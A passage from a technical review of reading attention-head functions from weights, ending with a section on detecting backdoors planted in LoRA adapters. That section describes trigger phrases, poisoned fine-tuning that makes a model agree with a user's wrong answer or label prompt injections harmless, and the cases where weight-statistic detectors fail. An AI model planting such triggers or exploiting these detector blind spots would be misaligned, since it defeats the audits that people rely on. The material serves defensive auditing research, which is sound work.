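Composition scores also change during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked them in a two-layer model. In later stages, scores fell between the heads that became induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads. Tracing heads back from the finished model can miss those that were induction heads only temporarily. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in three models with about a billion parameters, some heads stop being induction heads as training continues.

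### Training without the usual signature

Li tested whether induction requires any of these signatures by penalising the signatures while training small models. Each model had two layers of four heads and no MLPs. Every training sequence had its own random rule for which token followed which, and obeyed it 90% of the time. Memorising common sequences was useless, so the models had to learn induction. One penalty pushed the QK matrices to be symmetric, and another removed the sine term from rotary heads. Li trained five models for each condition.

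| Position scheme | Penalty | Average steps until induction formed | Compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 | |
| Learned | Antisymmetric part | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | None | 940 | |
| Rotary | Antisymmetric part | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| Rotary | Sine term | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Every penalised model learned the task as well as the unpenalised ones. With symmetric QK matrices, the rotary models used the sine term to find the previous token, as in the one-direction example. Without the sine term, they used a sum of cosines that still peaked at a distance of one. A low value on any of these statistics is therefore not evidence that a model lacks induction.

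Forcing symmetry on models with learned positions caused the longest delay, which surprised Li. Without that constraint, these small models learned an antisymmetric solution, while the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B look symmetric. Those three models trained on roughly a thousand times more data, which may have given them time to reach the symmetric solution, which is harder to find. A model's position scheme is therefore not enough to predict which profile its previous-token heads will have.

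## Relations other than copying

Eigenvalue scores describe how a head changes the logit of the token it attends to. Many heads raise the logit of a different token, as when attention to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday", and their eigenvalues give very little information about this effect.

### Why copying is a special case

Suppose that attending to any day of the week raises the next day's logit by 1 and has no other effect. Sunday leads back to Monday, so applying the 7 × 7 matrix seven times returns every day to itself. Each eigenvalue must therefore satisfy $\lambda^7 = 1$. The characteristic polynomial is $x^7 - 1$, so all seven solutions occur:

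$$\lambda_k = \cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} + i\,\sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6.$$

These eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle and add up to 0, so the eigenvalue copying score is 0, as it was for the cycle of four tokens. This matrix follows a rule perfectly, but a random matrix also scores about 0.

A plot of the eigenvalues would distinguish this head from a random matrix, since a random matrix's eigenvalues fill a disc and the head's lie on the disc's edge. But the plot would show only that the head moves seven tokens round a cycle. A head that promoted the previous day, or the day three days later, would have the same eigenvalues, because renaming the tokens doesn't change the eigenvalues. Copying avoids this problem because, in any vocabulary of more than two tokens, it is the only one-to-one mapping that stays the same however one renames the tokens.

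A head that only maps each letter to the next, or each country to its capital, has only zero eigenvalues because the sequence ends at Z or at the capital. Its score is therefore 0/0. As with $M_2$, a tiny side effect would then determine the score. The score would be 1 if the head also raised each attended token's own logit by 0.001, and −1 if it lowered that logit by the same amount.

Opposites show the same weakness. Let attention to "hot" or "cold" raise the other word's logit by 1 and change the attended word's own logit by $a$, where $a$ is between −1 and 1:

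$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \\ 1 & a \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $a + 1$ and $a - 1$, and their absolute values add up to 2, so the score is $a$. Three heads that raise the opposite word by the same amount can therefore have different scores: −1 for the antonym head in the earlier example, 0 for a head that leaves the attended word alone, and 1 for a head that raises both words equally.

### Successor heads and antonym heads

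The alternative is to choose a relation, list pairs of tokens related that way, and count how often the expanded OV matrix maps the first token of a pair to the second.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested whether attention heads map a token to its successor in an ordered sequence. Their list of tokens contains the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and the days and months with their abbreviations. They used the first MLP's output in place of the embedding and counted a success when a head gave the token's successor a higher logit than every other token in the same sequence. They call a head a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the list.

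This threshold is well above the success rate expected by chance, which is about 3%. But if each token counts once, numbers make up more than two thirds of the list, so a head that incremented only numbers would pass. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

A matrix that maps each number up to 199 exactly to the next has rank 199, which is more than a head with 64 or 128 inner dimensions can produce. The heads seem to get around this limit by using properties that many tokens share. In Pythia-1.4B, the vectors for "2", "32", "second" and "February" have a direction in common, one of ten that correspond to the last digit of a token's place in its sequence.

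The heads also favour later tokens over earlier ones. If a head affected only the attended token and those after it, its matrix would be triangular, like an attention pattern, and the entries that make it a successor head would not affect its eigenvalue score.

Gould and colleagues tested what the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B does on ordinary text by taking 128 random passages and replacing the head's direct contribution to the logits with an average. In the cases where the head reduced the loss, predicting successors accounted for 38.2% of its benefit. Another 28.7% fit none of their categories. The head also completes acronyms, for example by promoting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", which they could not have found from a list of successors.

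The search that found the antonym heads described earlier used a similar test on 54 pairs of opposites. The best head in Pythia-1b gave the listed opposite the highest logit among the 108 words a little over 60% of the time. Some of its failures came from the choice of pairs. For instance, the head mapped "loud" to "soft", but the list paired "loud" with "quiet". The search also found heads that raise the logits of all words in the same category, including both synonyms and opposites, as in the case $a = 1$.

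### Twenty relations in six models

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva turned this kind of test into a general method called MAPS. They compiled 20 relations, including a word and its first letter, a country and its capital, a verb and its past tense, and an English word and its French translation. For each model, they kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens. If $D_R$ is the list of pairs $(s, t)$ for relation $R$, a head's relation score is

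$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } D_R \text{ with } t \text{ among the } k \text{ largest entries in column } s}{\text{number of pairs in } D_R}.$$

The test for other relations is the top-$k$ copying test with a different target. For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary often has more tokens for the same word. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Reversing the sign of the matrix gives a score for suppressing the target.

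The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. As a control, Elhelo and Geva drew random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as the OV matrices in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached the threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 trained heads.

They then compared the relation scores with behaviour in two ways. First, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether the target was among the $k$ highest logits of the head's output at the last word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this behavioural score and the relation score was above 0.6 for 16 of 19 relations. Second, they removed heads in order of relation score and measured how often the model still answered questions that required the relation.

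| Relation | Correlation with behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy of Pythia 12B | After removing top-scoring heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Word to first letter | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
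| Copying | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Country to language | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The correlations mainly test whether the expanded matrix still describes the head after earlier layers have changed its input, because each prompt ends with the source word. They don't show whether the head attends to a country when the model needs a capital. Removing the heads gives better evidence that they matter for the task. But Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time, while only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the threshold for capitals, so the results support the ranking of heads more than the threshold.

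The method also flagged every name mover and negative name mover that earlier work had identified in GPT-2 small, plus 25 other heads that perform similar operations. This is further evidence that the IOI labels are incomplete.

### Heads that pass without knowing the relation

Random matrices are too easy a comparison here, as random orderings were for the copy score of name movers. GPT-2's tokeniser leaves 43 country-capital pairs. A head that raised the same ten capitals whatever it attended to would score 10/43, or 23%, and count as mapping countries to capitals. A head that always raised the few common pronouns, such as "he", "she", "it" and "they", could score 100% on nouns and pronouns. Such heads would behave the same way in a running model, so a high correlation with behaviour wouldn't identify them.

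Shuffling the targets would distinguish an indiscriminate head from one that maps countries to their capitals. If each country is paired with another country's capital, the indiscriminate head still scores 23%, while the other head's score should fall sharply. Shuffling would miss a head that responds to any year by promoting the ten nearest years, because that head would get a perfect score for "year to following year" and still do badly after shuffling. The stricter rule in *Successor Heads* would reject it, because the right answer must beat the other members of its sequence.

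### Readings that need no list

Checking weights against a list of relations can detect only those that someone thought to include and that pairs of tokens can express. Open-ended methods remove this limit, but a person or another model has to interpret the descriptions or lists of tokens they produce.

For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix enlarges most, found the five output tokens with the highest logits for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads, including a head that maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

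The singular value decomposition summarizes a head more compactly. It splits the head into parts and gives each part one list of tokens for the direction it reads and another for the direction it writes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the decomposition, without using any data, to heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

An analysis should compare what a part of the model reads with what it writes. For "hot" and "cold", it is enough to check two directions, the sum of the word vectors and their difference. A copying head preserves both, a suppressing head reverses both, and an antonym head preserves the sum and reverses the difference. Lists made only from what a head reads or only from what it writes, like those in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, could look identical for all three.

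Singular vectors can also be arbitrary. All the singular values of the days-of-the-week matrix are 1, so any seven perpendicular directions are a valid choice. One choice gives the perfect summary "reads Monday, writes Tuesday" and so on, while another mixes all seven days in every direction and gives lists that nobody could interpret. When singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can mix the singular vectors in a similar way.

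In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix match the features the head uses. They trained a small model whose head had to attend whenever one feature was present at the current position and another at the attended position. The leading singular vectors lined up with the two features. They also proved that the match is exact if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, and that correlations between features tilt the vectors away from the features.

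The match also held for 20 pairs of features, which training had made nearly perpendicular, but the researchers had given each pair a different strength, from 26 down to 7. If the strengths had been equal, the singular values could have been equal too, as in the days example, leaving the individual vectors undetermined.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. The explanations come from passages that activate each vector, so the method requires text as well as weights. In one head, the second pair of QK vectors connects festivals with months and holidays, so "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. The first pair in the same head concerns places and abbreviations, so a single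 label for the head would be misleading.

The explanations for the festival pair had F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00 for predicting which passages would activate the vectors, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. Cho and colleagues warn that such scores don't prove a vector is meaningful, because earlier studies obtained plausible explanations even for random directions. The zeroed singular value is therefore the stronger evidence.

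### Parameter decomposition

Singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another, and a head with 64 inner dimensions has at most 64 useful pairs of them. Parameter decomposition removes both restrictions. It expresses the weights as a sum of simple parts, possibly more parts than a matrix has rows or columns. The choice of parts depends partly on how the model behaves when some of them are removed.

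*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets the main requirements for decomposing a model's weights into parts. The parts should be faithful to the original weights and as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the next version of the method to Jenga, a game in which players try to remove blocks without toppling the tower.

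That version removes unneeded parts at random during training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead search for the removals that do the most damage, which is a harder test of whether the model doesn't need those parts. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Parts in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, including the parts that attend to the previous token. A statistic calculated one head at a time would capture only a fraction of such a mechanism.

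Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine a unique decomposition. For example, nothing in the matrix favours single days of the week over mixtures of them; single days are preferable only because the head receives one day at a time. They therefore tie each part of the weights to a feature in the model's activations, and train the parts to reproduce the output of the original matrix.

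They tested this on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four passages in which the same part was active and one in which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Qwen-3-8B, it picked correctly 57% of the time, compared with 22% for their run of the method from Bushnaq and colleagues. Guessing would give 20%. Each decomposition required training on 2 billion tokens, which takes far more computation than applying a few lines of code to the weights.

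Cao and colleagues also split GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. Without using the IOI labels in training, they recovered parts for duplicate tokens in head 3.0 and for induction in head 5.5, both of which feed S-inhibition head 8.6. Deleting one pair of query and key parts from head 8.6 largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. But they still had to work out what the parts did. One part in head 5.5 was for "token following a name", which is less specific than one would expect from the task, and they only partly understand several others that behave alike.

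## From a high score to a claim about what a head does

Suppose an attention head has an eigenvalue copying score of 0.9. A researcher might cite this as evidence that the head's OV matrix has a copying structure, that the head copies when the model processes ordinary text, or that the model's output depends on this copying. These are separate claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | How it can fail despite a high score |
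|---|---|---|
| The weights have the property | Compare several definitions, and compare the result with random weights | The matrix misleads the score, or the calculation uses the wrong embedding |
| The head behaves that way on real text | Record what the head attends to and writes on a broad sample of text | The head rarely attends to the tokens it would copy |
| The output depends on it | Change the head's output in the running model, and do the same to other heads for comparison | Other heads do the same job, or the model uses the head for something else |

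Researchers have rarely tested a head in all three ways, but *Copy Suppression* did so for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. It measured the head's suppression in its weights, on web text, and after removing everything else the head does.

### Comparing weight statistics with behaviour

Olsson and colleagues split induction into attending to the right token (which they call prefix matching) and copying it. They measured a behavioural score for each half separately on random tokens and compared each score with a statistic based on the weights.

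For copying, this was the eigenvalue copying score. For prefix matching, they used the composed matrices from the account of induction. They measured each earlier head's average attention to the preceding token on an example text, multiplied that head's composed matrix by this average, $p_k$, and took the trace of the sum:

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big(\sum_k p_k\, W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{(k)}\, W_E\Big)$$

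Here $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head under test and $W_{OV}^{(k)}$ to earlier head $k$. The factors $p_k$ account for where the earlier heads attend, which the 2021 corner test did not. But they come from running the model, so the statistic doesn't depend on weights alone. Contributions from different earlier heads can also cancel.

Olsson and colleagues report that the trace, like the eigenvalue score, correlated well with behaviour in small attention-only models, which had at most six layers with 12 heads each. They show both comparisons in plots but give no coefficients. They also calculated the trace and the behavioural scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but compared them only in the small models.

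Nobody appears to have repeated the eigenvalue comparison in larger models. The closest result for copying is the correlation of 0.73 that Elhelo and Geva found in Llama 3.1 8B, but they used a rank test, and each of their prompts ended with the token to be copied. For matching, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* linked key composition to the induction attention pattern in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results make it plausible that weights remain informative in larger models, but they don't show that the eigenvalue score finds the right heads there.

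Random tokens also don't show how much of what a head does on real text is copying, though they do prevent it from succeeding by predicting plausible words. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes one way to measure this in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only models, researchers replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head.

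Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's effect came from attention that the simple description of induction doesn't cover.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

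Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals, and apply it to a new case. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads, as the main cause. The output of a function-vector head represents the task in a compact form, and adding that output to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

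Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they ran each model on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens and measured the share of a head's attention that went to the token induction would predict. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much more strongly the model predicted the right answer.

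In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score had no heads in common with the top 2% on the other. In the other five models, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores could still be related. In GPT-2 small, the top 2% is only about three heads. Even in a model with 1,024 heads, two random groups of 20 would have no heads in common about two thirds of the time.

The percentiles are more informative. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. If the two scores were unrelated, each group would average near the 50th percentile on the other's score. A detector that flagged the top tenth of heads by induction score would therefore also flag many function-vector heads.

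Yin and Steinhardt then removed up to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

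The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on tasks of this kind, whereas the induction score measures only attention. This advantage doesn't explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones. More likely, heads that scored high on both measures had caused most of the original effect.

The result also depends on which output one measures. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In their small attention-only models, almost all of this improvement appeared to come from induction heads. They ran no ablations (experiments that remove heads) on their full-scale models. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the same measure more than removing function-vector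 heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

Induction heads also seem important for literal copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for heads that recurred in the copying circuits it found for different inputs. In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, heads with the induction attention pattern had at least 6.3 times higher odds of recurring than other heads. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with the pattern recurred. So the claim that a model depends on its induction heads can be true for repeating text but mostly false for learning a task from examples.

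A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, but the reverse never happened. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but they haven't tested whether preventing induction would stop function-vector heads from forming.

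### What removing a head can miss

Removing a head can make it look less important than it is, because later heads may compensate. *Copy Suppression* measured this in GPT-2 small by removing the name movers in layer 9 on the IOI task and recording how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the compensation. With the name movers gone, the model predicted the correct name less strongly, so these heads had less to suppress.

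A head can matter for a task without scoring highly for the expected mechanism. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studied how small models get the final answer to an arithmetic problem from the working they have written out. It multiplied each head's prefix-matching score by its copying score and compared the 20 highest-scoring heads with the 20 that had the largest causal effect. The two lists shared seven heads in a Gemma model, five in a Llama model and two in a Qwen model. The Qwen model has 336 heads, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 1.2. A detector that found every strong induction head would have missed most of the heads that mattered for this task.

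Removing a head may do harm for reasons other than the behaviour that its score measures. Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads in the IOI circuit signal where the repeated name occurred, rather than copying a token into the answer. Editing QK matrices showed that two induction heads can depend very differently on the same part of their weights. Some of the traces that a backdoor leaves in a model also do not cause the backdoor's behaviour.

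Dahiya and Blondin used a more specific intervention on the Pythia heads that favoured the repeated name. They changed what the heads should copy by replacing the value vector at the name's first mention with that of another name, and left everything else alone. A head that only detects repetition would still favour the repeated name, while a head that copies would favour the substitute. They base their claim about copying on interventions like this one, and treat copying scores, such as 0.674 for head 5.9, as descriptions of heads they had already identified. They point out that a head's output can look like copying even if that part of the output isn't what affects the model's answer.

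### Heads with more than one role

Yamagiwa and colleagues also report a high induction score for head 10.7, the negative name mover, but that score measures only where the head attends. *Copy Suppression* measured what heads write on repeated random tokens as well, and found that head 10.7 suppressed the correct next token more than any other head in GPT-2 small. An attention score alone would therefore group it with the induction heads, although it suppresses the token they promote.

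Copy suppression can explain both results. Once earlier heads predict the next token of a repeated sequence, head 10.7 attends to that token's earlier occurrence, which is also where an induction head attends. The head may therefore score high on both tests because of a single role.

Other heads seem to have several roles. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that continue random sequences and also do more abstract work. One helps translate between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20, so a search for strong copying heads could easily miss it. Another, which scores 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying, recognises which template a line of text follows and gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same template.

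Removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that removal can show that a head matters without showing what it does. Splitting the head into parts can help distinguish its functions. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to GPT-2 small and learned which directions mattered for a task. They found that name mover 9.9 recognises names, favours new ones and inhibits others along separate, perpendicular directions.

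One label can also cover several mechanisms. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole concepts, which may take several tokens to write. It found few heads, if any, that were causally important for both. A score based on single tokens would therefore mostly detect the heads that copy the next token.

In the small character-level model described earlier, the copying score was correct, but the guess about what the head did was wrong. The model's only candidate for copying scored well above the other heads, none of which exceeded 0.35. Of all characters, this head promoted the quotation mark most strongly when attending to that same character, so the researcher who trained the model suspected that it kept track of open quotations. On test sentences, however, it attended to whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of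 the current character, which made it an induction head. The score had correctly identified it as a copying head but did not indicate when it would copy.

The same head raised the logit of a closing bracket when it attended to an opening one, which suggested that it closed brackets. But it attended to the latest bracket whether or not that bracket still needed closing, so it had only part of the mechanism needed to close brackets correctly. These tests used only a few handwritten sentences, so they are better at ruling out the two guesses than at establishing everything the head does.

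### When the mechanism is rare

A detector can make few errors and still be wrong about most of the heads it flags. Suppose 10 heads out of 10,000 have a certain mechanism, and a statistic flags 95% of those heads and 1% of the others. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 heads with the mechanism and 99.9 of the 9,990 without it, so only about 9% of the flagged heads have the mechanism.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of heads have the mechanism, $s$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

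$$\text{share of flagged heads that are genuine} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Detecting all 10 heads would barely help, because the share would still be about 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | Genuine heads flagged | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

The same detector would look excellent where the mechanism is common. In the one-layer model where Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of 12 heads to be copying, over 99% of the flagged heads would be copying heads at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Success on copying in a small model is therefore weak evidence of how well a statistic would detect a rare mechanism.

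This problem affects statistics for pairs of heads even in small models, which is why the projection kernel could have a high ROC-AUC but a very low PR-AUC in GPT-2 small.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave about 9 genuine heads and 1 false alarm. Two weight statistics are unlikely to be that independent. For example, the trace and the eigenvalue copying score always have the same sign, so a matrix that produces a false alarm on one will often produce one on the other. A behavioural test or an intervention is a better second step, and it would need to cover only about 109 heads instead of 10,000.

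It is also hard to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. In GPT-2 small, 108 heads have none of the 36 labels that Yamagiwa and colleagues used. Even if all 108 lacked the mechanism and a statistic flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of 108 heads about 5% of the time. With a 2.7% false-alarm rate, only about 3% of the flagged heads in the example would have the mechanism. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test the statistic on about 3,000 heads known to lack the mechanism and get no false alarms.

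## Finding planted triggers from a change in weights

Researchers who need more labelled cases can plant backdoors in models themselves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. Attackers usually plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the output they want. Researchers who train the models themselves know which ones have a backdoor and what triggers it, so they don't have to infer the right answer from attention patterns or ablations. This makes backdoors the best-measured case of auditing a model from its weights.

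Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The models were also trained to agree with the user when the question begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, such a model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question starts with the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. For a working backdoor, this rate is close to 1, and accuracy on ordinary prompts does not change.

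An auditor often has the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. The weight difference is then

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}},$$

calculated separately for each weight matrix. It contains everything that fine-tuning changed, most of which usually concerns the ordinary task.

### Classifiers for adapters

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which are small add-on matrices that store the weight difference in compressed form. For a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores the difference as $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. This takes 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

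*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for the change to each of a layer's query, key, value and output matrices, 20 in total. The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm measure the size of a change. Two more, the largest $p_i$ and the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measure how far a few directions dominate it, where $p_i$ is singular value $i$ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The fifth, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the matrix are much larger than the rest.

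For example, a change with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a largest share of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.94. If all four values were 2.5, the share would be 0.25 and the entropy 1.39. The researchers expected backdoors to look more like the first case, because a backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one response.

As with attention heads, a small matrix is enough for the calculation, but reversing the factors would change the singular values. The researchers instead write $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Then

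$$\Delta W = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top,$$

and the 16 × 16 matrix in brackets has the same nonzero singular values as $\Delta W$, because the outer factors don't change lengths.

A logistic regression combined the 20 statistics into one score. The researchers trained a separate regression for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. In every family, the regression correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned held-out adapters.

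This is a strong result, but with only 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The held-out adapters also contained the same two triggers as the training ones (the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:"), so the test shows that the classifier works on new adapters but leaves its performance on new attacks untested.

No single statistic would have been enough. Averaged over the four matrices, the two measures of size had ROC-AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The best statistic was the largest share for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). These figures overstate how well the statistics work, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each one in whichever direction, high or low, worked better for each model and matrix.

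*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) also reports that a classifier separated abnormal from healthy adapters without error on a held-out test set of 11, but those adapters had no trigger. Paul made most of the abnormal adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reversed the pairs so that the model learned to prefer the worse answers.

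However, all the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method rather than the harm. A comparison within DPO avoids this problem. The classifier perfectly separated adapters trained to prefer harmful answers from those trained to prefer unhelpful ones, but the test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

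Paul also took a classifier trained on DPO adapters and tested it on adapters made without training, by writing a chosen direction straight into the matrices. The classifier scored all of these as less abnormal than any DPO adapter. The directly written adapters produced incoherent text, so they aren't a realistic attack, but the result shows how much a classifier can depend on how its training examples were made.

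An earlier pilot by Paul suggests that averages can miss changes in a model. After 600 steps of reversed training, the norm and two measures of rank had come within 4% of their healthy averages, even though the model's behaviour had diverged the most by then. A classifier that used separate values for each layer still worked.

### The reported fall at larger scale

Khilar cites a fall in ROC-AUC from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion. These figures come from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) and describe a single statistic, not either classifier above.

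Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model through the text it processes. The phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the poisoned adapters label any injection harmless. For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries, then took the standard deviation of the 196 results. A high value means training changed some matrices much more than others.

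At 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 poisoned adapters had higher values than all four clean ones. A random ordering has a 1 in 46,376 chance of putting the four clean adapters at the bottom, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though Lelle compared 19 statistics. But Lelle picked the best statistic using the same adapters that produced the perfect separation, and the gap between the highest clean value (1.052 × 10⁻⁴) and the lowest poisoned value (1.062 × 10⁻⁴) was small.

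| Model | Clean and poisoned adapters | ROC-AUC, standard deviation of norms | ROC-AUC, mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

An ROC-AUC of 0.645 for the 7B model means that the poisoned adapter had the higher value in 49 of the 76 pairs of a poisoned and a clean adapter. Each clean adapter appears in a quarter of those pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the separation is clearly no longer perfect.

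Lelle traces the fall to the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores in the 1.5B model, but by about a quarter of one in the 7B model. The 7B adapters all scored between 5.73 and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ with seed 1 and between 6.23 and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ with seed 42, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had, including none. The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model, where the attack succeeded 96% of the time with 15 poisoned examples. The smaller model needed about 23 for a similar rate.

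Scale can't fully explain the failures, because the statistic also failed on the 1B Llama model, the smallest of the three. The mean norm worked there, but with only three poisoned and three clean adapters, a random statistic separates the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so one or two of the 19 candidates would be expected to do so by chance. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter of rank 32.

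The two studies of backdoored adapters also found different signs of a backdoor. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, norms worked best and several measures of concentration performed close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of clean adapters may explain the difference. Lelle trained all of them for one task, so their norms were nearly equal and a small increase stood out. The other team's clean adapters covered eight datasets, from arithmetic to film reviews, and differences between tasks could easily hide a small change in norm.

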